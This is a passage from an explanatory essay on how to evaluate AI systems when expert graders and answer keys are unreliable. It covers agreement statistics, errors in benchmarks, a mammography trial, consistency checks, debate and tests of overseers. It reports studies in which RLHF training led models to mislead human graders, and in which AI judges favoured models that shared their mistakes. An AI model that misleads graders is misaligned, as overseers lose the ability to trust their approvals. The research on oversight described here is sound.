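Richie and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated graders. For each case, two graders had the same probability of answering "yes", but each drew their answer separately, so they often differed. A model trained on 1,000 of their answers learned which answer was more likely and always gave it. On new cases, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two graders and about 0.35 between the model and a grader.

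They then made the simulation more realistic by giving the graders different cut-points, making them more consistent, and hiding from the model one of the two factors the graders used. The model still beat human agreement under a broad range of conditions, but it fell behind when the hidden factor mattered enough. In the first simulation, human agreement also roughly predicted the model's score, with a correlation of 0.48, which may explain why so many people have mistaken human agreement for a limit.

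Their simulation defines correct answers only by the graders' own tendencies, so the model's higher score shows that it was more consistent than the graders, not that it knew more. If 70% of experts would answer "yes" to a case, two chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while an AI that always answers "yes" will agree with 70% of them. The AI's agreement rate is 12 points higher than the experts' whether or not "yes" is right.

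*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) makes a similar point about a dataset for detecting controversial topics. A classifier that scores higher than a reasonable simulation of a human may have learned the noise in the labels. The paper concludes that researchers had exhausted the dataset and needed more labels to tell good methods apart. Richie and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake of abandoning expensive labels as soon as a model matches human agreement. A score above human agreement may reflect real progress, but the same labels often cannot show whether it does.

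The chest X-ray data in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* show how an AI's apparent superiority can mislead. On images of tubes and pacemakers where the five radiologists had split 3 to 2, four AI models had an average F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the three extra radiologists. But on the unanimous images, the radiologists scored far higher than Gemini 3.

### When experts make the same mistakes

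If errors are independent and graders are right more than half the time, an AI that agrees with graders more often than they agree with each other is more accurate than they are. The difference between the two agreement rates is (*p* − *q*)(2*q* − 1), where *p* is the AI's accuracy and *q* is the graders', so it is positive only when *p* is greater than *q*. If the AI and the graders share errors, the AI can exceed human agreement without being more accurate.

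Suppose 5% of cases are misleading, such as a rare cancer that looks like a harmless mole. Each expert gets 90% of the misleading cases wrong and 10% of the others, and within each group the experts make their mistakes independently. One AI system always gives the answer that most experts would give, and another is always right.

| | Gives the experts' usual answer | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 95% of ordinary cases | 90% | 90% |
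| Agreement on the 5% of misleading cases | 90% | 10% |
| Overall agreement with an expert | 90% | 86% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 100% |

With a pass threshold of 88% agreement, the system that misses all the rare cancers would pass and the one that finds them all would fail. Raising the threshold to 89% would not help, because making the second system more accurate cannot raise its score.

The experts' grades don't reveal this problem. Two experts agree on 82% of the misleading cases, mostly by making the same mistake, and on 82% of the ordinary ones. Two experts who were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors would also agree on 82% of cases, but the experts in this example are right only 86% of the time.

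A larger panel slightly widens the first system's lead over the perfect one. Against the majority vote of three experts, the first system scores 97.2% and the perfect one 92.5%. With a very large panel, the scores approach 100% and 95%, because the majority is then almost always wrong on the misleading cases.

An AI can even agree with experts more often than they agree with each other while being less accurate than they are. Suppose a quarter of the cases are confusing, and each expert gets only 40% of these right but 90% of the rest. The experts are then right on 77.5% of cases and agree with each other on 74.5%. An AI that always gives the more common expert answer agrees with them on 82.5% of cases but is right on only 75%, because it gets every confusing case wrong, while individual experts get some of them right.

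### Working back to true accuracy

It is tempting to solve the agreement equation for the AI's accuracy. If *a* is the observed agreement:

*p* = (*a* + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1)

The result is very sensitive to the graders' accuracy, which evaluators rarely know to within a few points. These are the estimates for an AI that agrees with its graders on 86% of cases:

| If each grader is right | The AI's estimated accuracy |
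|---|---|
| 95% | 90% |
| 92% | 93% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 88% | 97% |
| 85% | 101%, which is impossible |

At the same 86% agreement, the AI is worse than its graders if they are right more than about 92.4% of the time, and better if they are right less often. Sampling error adds uncertainty. In a test of 500 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement would run from about 83% to 89%, so even if the evaluators knew that the graders were right exactly 90% of the time, the AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 91% to 99%.

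An impossible value shows that at least one assumption is wrong. The graders may be more accurate than the evaluators thought, or the AI may share the graders' errors. The assumptions can also be wrong when the value is plausible. In the example with the rare cancers, an evaluator who used the experts' agreement to estimate their accuracy at 90% would conclude that the first AI was perfect and the second was right 95% of the time, when in fact the second was perfect and the first was right 95% of the time.

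The hidden-truth models used to build reference standards have the same weakness, because they also infer accuracy from agreement.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) takes a more cautious approach, estimating the highest accuracy the graders could have and the lowest accuracy the AI could have instead of exact values. If the AI's lower limit is above the graders' upper limit, the AI is more accurate.

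Suppose the graders are equally accurate and their errors are either independent or tend to coincide. If each is right on a fraction *q* of cases, two graders will both be right on at least *q*² of them, so *q* can't be more than the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree on 82% of cases, their accuracy is at most 90.6%. The AI's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the panel's combined answer. An AI that is right 95% of the time will match the majority vote of three 90% accurate graders on 92.5% of cases. Because 92.5% is above 90.6%, the evaluators would correctly conclude that the AI was better than a single grader.

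The upper limit on the experts' accuracy holds even when they share errors, but the lower limit on the AI's accuracy can fail if the AI shares the experts' errors. In the example where a quarter of the cases are confusing, the upper limit on the experts' accuracy is 86.3%. The AI matches the majority of three experts on 89.1% of cases, so the method would certify it as superhuman even though it is less accurate than the average expert. The method is therefore useful only if there is a separate reason to believe that the AI has not learned the experts' mistakes.

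### Wrong answers in the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects, shows how these problems arise in practice. Experts wrote the questions and answers. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), HLE accepted only questions that leading AI models failed. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

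Selecting questions that models fail also selects for wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. The models fail all 50 because their answers don't match the wrong keys, and they also fail 190 of the 950 sound questions. The finished test then has 240 questions, and the share with a wrong key has risen from 5% to 21%.

If a later model solves 90% of the 190 sound questions, it will score 71%. It will seem to have failed 69 questions, but the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A perfect model would score only 79%.

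Several groups have since checked the answers to HLE and to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems:

| Who checked | What they checked | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools | HLE chemistry and biology | 29% of answers conflicted with published research |
| HLE's makers | A health-focused part of HLE | 18% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 HLE physics questions | 16 answers were wrong or physically impossible |
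| Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath | All of FrontierMath | 42% of problems had errors |

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse reached that figure by combining human review with AI analysis. The LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes a margin of 3.7 points and FutureHouse's suspicion that the incentives used to build the test were to blame. The exam's makers put the error rate at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The measured error rate of an answer key therefore depends on how evaluators combine the opinions of experts who disagree.

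*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) started with 99 physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Besides the 16 with bad answers, the paper mentions some that were physically ill-posed and three set in imaginary universes. The rules of those universes were too vague to give a unique answer, so there would be no point in looking for a better answer key for those three.

The FrontierMath audit suggests that AI can help find mistakes that expert mathematicians missed when writing and vetting the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Before the update, an AI that solved every problem correctly could have received a low score.

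Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, measured how much a bad key affects scores. Experts, with help from AI models, confirmed 668 HLE questions as they stood and corrected another 1,143. They left 689 as uncertain because they could not settle the answer with the expertise and evidence they had. Some corrections only changed the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring. The researchers then scored AI models on the original and corrected versions:

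| Model | All text questions, before | All text questions, after | Corrected questions only, before | Corrected questions only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

"Corrected questions" are those whose question or answer changed. Comparing the gains suggests that corrected questions make up about a quarter of the text questions. GPT-5.2 scored below the other two models on these questions before the corrections and above them afterwards, so the errors did not lower every model's score equally.

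Some of the increase may come from the way the audit worked. Zhai and colleagues ran several AI models on each question and flagged those where the models strongly disagreed with the key. As with the lung scans, this tends to miss errors that the models and the key share, so the corrected set could overstate the models' accuracy. Rewriting an unclear question can also make it easier.

Even experts in the subject could disagree with one of Zhai and colleagues' corrections to the answer key. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. If the same model does both jobs, what share of its own drafts will it accept? The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value, but an engineer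 testing a real system could reasonably defend the original.

HLE's makers have since released a refined version, HLE-Diamond. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the independent AI tester Artificial Analysis, describes it as 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, with a language model checking whether each answer matches the key. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original HLE among its older tests.

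Scores on the original may have little room left to improve. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If 18% of the answer keys were wrong in every subject and the model never matched a wrong key, the highest possible score would be 82%, and Fable 5.2 would be right on about 90% of the questions with correct keys. This is only a rough illustration, because error rates differ between subjects.

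### Graders who also train the AI

An AI can learn from weak graders and become better than they are. The best-known experiment on this is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a weak AI model in place of the people. The weak model labelled the training data, and a stronger model learned from those labels, mistakes included.

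"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured success as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong one would reach 90% if it trained on correct answers. If it reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to GPT-3.5, but only when the training method encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

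Larger student models agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although all of them were trained to imitate the supervisor. An evaluator who used the supervisor's labels as the answer key would have counted this improvement as failure.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) shows mathematically that, in a simplified setting, the student's improvement over its supervisor is at least as large as its remaining disagreement with the supervisor's labels. The result assumes that the student already has what it needs to represent the right answers. Without that assumption, disagreement is not evidence of improvement, since a model that answers at random also disagrees with its supervisor.

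These experiments used models that are now old. The researchers also always had the true answers, so they could check whether the student had improved. A hospital whose only evidence is its own doctors' opinions can't check this in the same way.

Training on graders' approval can also make the grades less reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a reading or programming question. After training, they approved more of the model's answers, but the model was not right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming questions.

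Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and graders accept 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They approve 54 + 12 = 66 answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that graders accept half of them, approval rises to 54 + 20 = 74. The model would now pass a 70% threshold, although it still answers only 60 questions correctly.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* (2025) re-examined the code used by Wen and colleagues and attributed much of their result to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. It corrected one of the experiments and did not find the effect. It did not dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but the original study is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training. It is still sensible to keep the people whose ratings trained a system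 off the panel that decides whether it passes, and to check some approved answers against an independent source.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An AI judge can also share errors with the system it grades. Suppose a judge and two candidate systems are each right 90% of the time. One candidate's errors are independent of the judge's, so the judge marks 82% of its answers as correct. The other makes exactly the same mistakes as the judge and scores 100%, even though the two candidates are equally accurate.

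*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. Earlier research had shown that AI judges often favour their own answers. These results show that they can also favour similar models from other companies, so choosing a judge from a different developer may not be enough to avoid the bias.

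Their similarity measure starts from the same agreement equation. It subtracts the agreement expected if two models with the given accuracies made independent errors from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible excess. The full version also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to its answers. On yes-or-no answers alone, the calculation would clearly separate the two systems in the rare-cancer example. The AI that gives the experts' usual answer is right 95% of the time and an expert 86%, so independent errors would produce 82.4% agreement. The observed agreement is 90%, so the similarity is (0.90 − 0.824)/(1 − 0.824) = 0.43. For the perfect AI, it is 0. However, the calculation needs the true answers, at least for a sample of cases.

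Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this trend continues, agreement between leading models will become less informative. It was already a poor guide in Mao's astronomy study, where the leading models agreed with each other far more than the two human graders did.

Models also gain less from training on each other's answers when they share the same knowledge and mistakes. When Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment, the strong model improved more if its supervisor had different strengths.

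### Signs that an AI has passed its graders

No agreement score can show by itself that an AI is better than its graders. Several patterns make it more likely, but each has other possible causes:

| Sign | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| The AI agrees with the graders more than they agree with each other | The AI is more consistent than they are, or has learned their shared mistakes |
| A newer version agrees less with the graders but does better on cases with a biopsy | The biopsied cases are unusual, and the newer version is worse on the rest |
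| The AI's score rises when experts correct the answer key | AI models helped to choose the corrections, or the new questions are easier |
| The AI is very confident when it disagrees with the key | The AI is overconfident in general |
| Several AI systems give the same answer, and the key differs | The systems learned the same mistake from similar training data |
| Other experts, who don't know which answer is whose, usually prefer the AI's | These experts share the AI's blind spots, or the AI's answers are better written |

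On the questions that *HLE-Verified* corrected, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 63 to 28 on the scale Zhai and colleagues used. The model had often been confident because it was right and the answer key was wrong. But across all the text questions, the gap was still 36 after the corrections, so the model's confidence was far from a reliable guide to whether it was right.

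The most direct test of whether the AI is better than the experts looks like asking a new expert to judge the cases where the AI and the first expert disagree. If the AI is right on 95% of cases and the experts on 90%, with independent errors, the new expert should prefer the AI's answer in about 64% of those disagreements. If the AI were only as good as the experts, the figure would be 50%. About 75 disagreements would usually be enough to distinguish 64% from 50%.

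When experts share errors, the test can favour the wrong system. In the rare-cancer example, a new expert would side with the perfect AI in 64% of its disagreements with the first expert, but would side with the AI that gives the experts' usual answer in 90% of its disagreements. The new expert is likely to repeat the first expert's mistake on a rare cancer, so the perfect AI is marked wrong again in most of those cases. A biopsy would show that the perfect AI was right in all of its disagreements.

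## Finding evidence that does not depend on unaided graders

A biopsy can reveal a mistake that every expert shares, but many tasks have no equivalent test. Evaluators can instead wait to see what happens to patients, have a computer check the answers, look for contradictions among the AI's own answers, or give human judges AI help and measure how many errors they catch. These methods support different kinds of pass threshold, and each still requires people to trust something.

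### Patient outcomes: the MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the MASAI trial, which tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme by counting interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

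The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so they had to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was less than 1.2 times the standard rate. The table's counts of cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
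| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper bound was below 1.20, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. By the usual approximation, two or three more in the AI group would have raised the upper bound above 1.20. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

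Outcomes can be ambiguous even in a trial this large. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw no abnormality in 82 of the women. If the same was true in Sweden, radiologists could have caught only about 31% of interval cancers. AI-supported reading could then miss 50% more of these visible cancers and raise the total number of interval cancers by only about 16%, which is within the margin.

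The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If AI-supported reading had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but prevented no interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76) = 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those might never have harmed anyone. The position paper argues that the extra cancers were mostly small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Still, only longer follow-up can show how many of these women needed treatment.

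MASAI's main result appeared about three years after the last woman enrolled, and by then the software had changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital buying version 2.1 has to assume that the trial's result still applies.

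The trial also tested radiologists working with AI, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It can support a threshold for that arrangement but not for software working alone.

Some decisions make it impossible to check the prediction behind them. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail because software predicts another crime, nobody will learn whether the suspect would have committed it if released.

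### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a computer can check an answer completely. In 1998, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 about the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof in a form that let a computer check every step, finishing in 2014. Evaluators can grade an AI's proofs the same way if the AI writes them in such a form.

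A machine-checked proof passes if the checker accepts it, so nobody needs to measure how often mathematicians agree about it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, that the proof adds no unusual assumptions, and that the checking program works. This is much less work than checking the proof themselves, because the statement is usually a tiny part of the file.

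A valid proof of the wrong statement can be useless. Suppose a developer proves that a dosing program never recommends more than the maximum safe dose for the weight a nurse enters. A program that always recommends a dose of zero would satisfy this statement. The proof also wouldn't protect a child whose weight the nurse entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

A proof also applies only under the conditions in its statement. It might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error as long as it runs one task at a time and its inputs stay below a certain size. A company relying on this proof needs to check that it uses the program within those limits.

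Most expert judgements have no formal statement to prove. A hospital can use proofs for parts of a system, such as its dose calculations, but not for its diagnoses, because no proof can show that a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour.

### Contradictions among the AI's answers

Evaluators can sometimes show that an AI is wrong without knowing the right answer. If triage software recommends hospital for a patient with a temperature of 39°C but staying at home for an otherwise identical patient at 40°C, at least one recommendation must be wrong.

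*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. Evaluators choose a rule that the true answers must obey, generate sets of related questions, and look for answers that break the rule. The researchers tested the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 positions in which this makes no difference to the game. In 0.09% of them, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In another position, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but this fell to zero after Black played the move the program recommended.

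Random testing misses many of these failures. When Fluri and colleagues used a search program to look for positions that would cause contradictions, they found four to ten times as many large contradictions as with random testing, depending on the run. They also asked an early ChatGPT model to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it refused bail at first but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

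Contradictions in an AI's answers, like disagreement between two graders, put a lower limit on the error rate. A pass threshold can therefore fail any AI that exceeds a maximum contradiction rate, whatever its other scores. But an AI that gives the same wrong answer every time has a contradiction rate of zero.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often models' wrong answers are consistent. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and financial reports, then asked again after rewording or translating the questions, reordering the options or making other changes. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. For more than three-quarters of these, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

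Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. This is useful, but most of the errors would remain among the answers that the evaluators had marked as reliable. Asking a second model didn't solve the problem either. If the two models' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 items they shared. Both were wrong on 282 items, and on 159 of those, both were consistently wrong.

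Consistency also becomes a worse guide to accuracy when developers aim for it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that AI forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to predict better. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to remove certain contradictions improved neither its predictions nor its consistency on other checks. Evaluators should therefore keep some of their checks secret from the developer.

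More consistent models are not always safer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether it had that property. The models whose judgments more often confirmed that their outputs had the property also repeated more of the medical mistakes in a physician-confirmed set. A result from ten models is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason not to choose a medical AI for its consistency.

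Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, shows how to calculate from AI judges' disagreements whether at least one of them must fall below a required level of accuracy, though not which one. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that this approach can never reveal a mistake that all the judges make.

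### Sandwiching: testing oversight while experts can still check it

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. Such methods are hard to test on questions that nobody can answer, so Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed an approach now called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the AI knows more than the human participants but less than experts. The participants use the oversight method without help from experts, whose answers are used only to score the result. If the method works, there is some reason to trust it when no experts are available.

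Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first small experiment of this kind. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI they knew was unreliable. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams, and others were about long stories that participants had only five minutes to read.

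| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On the exam questions, people with the AI closed a little over half of the gap between unaided people and experts. But anyone could have scored 66% by copying the AI's best answers, and people with the AI closed only about 40% of the gap between that score and the experts' score.

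Bowman and colleagues acknowledged limits to their result. They told participants the right answer after each question, which would be impossible in real use. They also excluded two participants, one from each group of five, because those two did better alone than the AI did. Even when the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

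In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data and found a less impressive explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and copied the AI's when they didn't. This works well while people know things the AI doesn't, but it will help less as AI improves.

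In a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each person got four questions, chosen so that the AI's own answer was right on exactly three. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% before they talked to the AI to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but it did not significantly raise their overall accuracy. In a second experiment, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their own research online, even when those answers were wrong.

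A threshold should therefore require an oversight method to do better than accepting whatever the AI says. It should also require a minimum success rate on the cases where the AI is wrong, because oversight can help only in those cases.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong.

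*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results on debate, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help judges. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the new evidence the judge saw rather than from the arguments.

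More recent experiments suggest that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They arranged the groups so that about half started with a wrong belief about the topic.

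| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several judges, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is still a poor score on questions with two options. The percentages imply that about 92 people were in this group, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68% and includes 50%, the score expected from guessing. The gap between the final scores after debate and after consultancy could also be due to chance. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. So although debate helped, these judges should not decide whether a medical AI passes.

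AI judges gained less from reading the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the other models did not change significantly. Letting AI judges discuss the case could make their judgments worse. In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave in 25.8% of the time when they were right but only 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern.

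### Critiques

In a simpler method, one AI answers the question and a second AI, the critic, looks for mistakes in the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. A weaker AI judge decided whether each answer was correct, either after the first AI alone had argued for it or after an exchange between the first AI and a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The table gives the judge's gain in macro F1, the measure used for HealthBench.

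| Stronger AI and its judge | Task | Judge's gain with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, could be chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | None |

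In the three pairs that improved, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input that made the program fail. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked the answers much less often once a critic was involved, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest asking, before using a critic, whether it is better than the judge at spotting mistakes and whether the judge will check what it says. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody knows whether this holds for tasks that a computer can't check.

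Extra rounds may be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge's verdicts to train other models. An additional reply helped a weaker judge, and training then worked nearly as well as with a stronger judge and fewer rounds.

Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes reported flaws that were not there. A test of an AI critic therefore has to count false alarms as well as the errors it helps people catch.

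### A threshold for the overseers

The people who oversee an AI need their own pass threshold. Evaluators can set one by planting known errors among the AI's answers and counting how many the overseers catch. They also include answers they know are right, to measure false alarms.

Suppose 10% of an AI's answers are wrong, and the overseers catch 85% of planted errors and wrongly reject 5% of right answers. Of 1,000 answers, they will reject 85 wrong ones and 45 right ones. Of the 870 they accept, 15 (1.7%) will be wrong.

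The same calculation gives the detection rate the overseers need. If the hospital can tolerate errors in at most 2% of accepted answers, the overseers must catch at least 83% of the errors. But if they catch 85 out of 100 planted errors, the lower 95% confidence bound on their detection rate is only about 78%, so they have not shown that they reach 83%. They would need to catch about 90 to show that.

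The evaluators should calculate the detection rate separately for each kind of error. If the overseers catch 95% of wrong doses but only 50% of missed drug interactions, the hospital could rely on them for doses and send questions about interactions to a pharmacist. The evaluators should also repeat the test whenever the AI changes. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared several kinds of oversight in games and found that all of them worked less well as the overseen AI became stronger.

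### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The calculation goes badly wrong if the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones. In the example, the overseers rejected 130 of 1,000 answers. The evaluators don't know the AI's true error rate, so they might estimate it from this figure:

error rate = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the planted-error results, this gives (0.13 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 10%. But suppose the overseers catch only 40% of the AI's real errors:

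| | Real errors are like the planted ones | Real errors are harder to spot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real errors caught | 85% | 40% |
| Answers rejected | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong answers in total | 100 | 229 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 870 (1.7%) | 137 of 870 (16%) |

The hospital would see the same number of rejected answers in both cases. It would believe that fewer than 2% of the accepted answers were wrong when the true figure was 16%.

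Real errors may well be harder to spot than planted ones. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) studied AI models that check whether a text says anything its source does not support. The models most often missed statements that were true but absent from the source, probably because these matched what the models had learned. They caught 88.1% of a set of counterfactual errors, which contradicted it. Changing facts at random will mostly create these easier, counterfactual errors.

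The best planted errors are therefore real mistakes by the AI that a biopsy or later events revealed. Recchia and colleagues did something similar by choosing questions that the AI had answered wrongly. Even these mistakes may be easier to catch than average, because somebody has already found them. Evaluators can add harder cases by asking a strong AI to write convincing wrong answers and having experts confirm the errors.

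The frequency of planted errors also matters, because an overseer who expects one answer in four to be wrong will probably look harder than one who sees a mistake once a month. Mixing a few planted errors into ordinary work, without telling the overseers which they are, gives a more realistic result than a separate test. The evaluators must remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

Evaluators can also check whether an AI judge uses the evidence at all. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) tested whether nine AI judges changed their verdicts when items about images were edited, or when the images were blanked or swapped. A judge that gives the same verdicts without the image is not relying on it. But a judge that misses an edit may be using the image and still be unable to see the change.

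### Extending human judgement or moving the trust elsewhere

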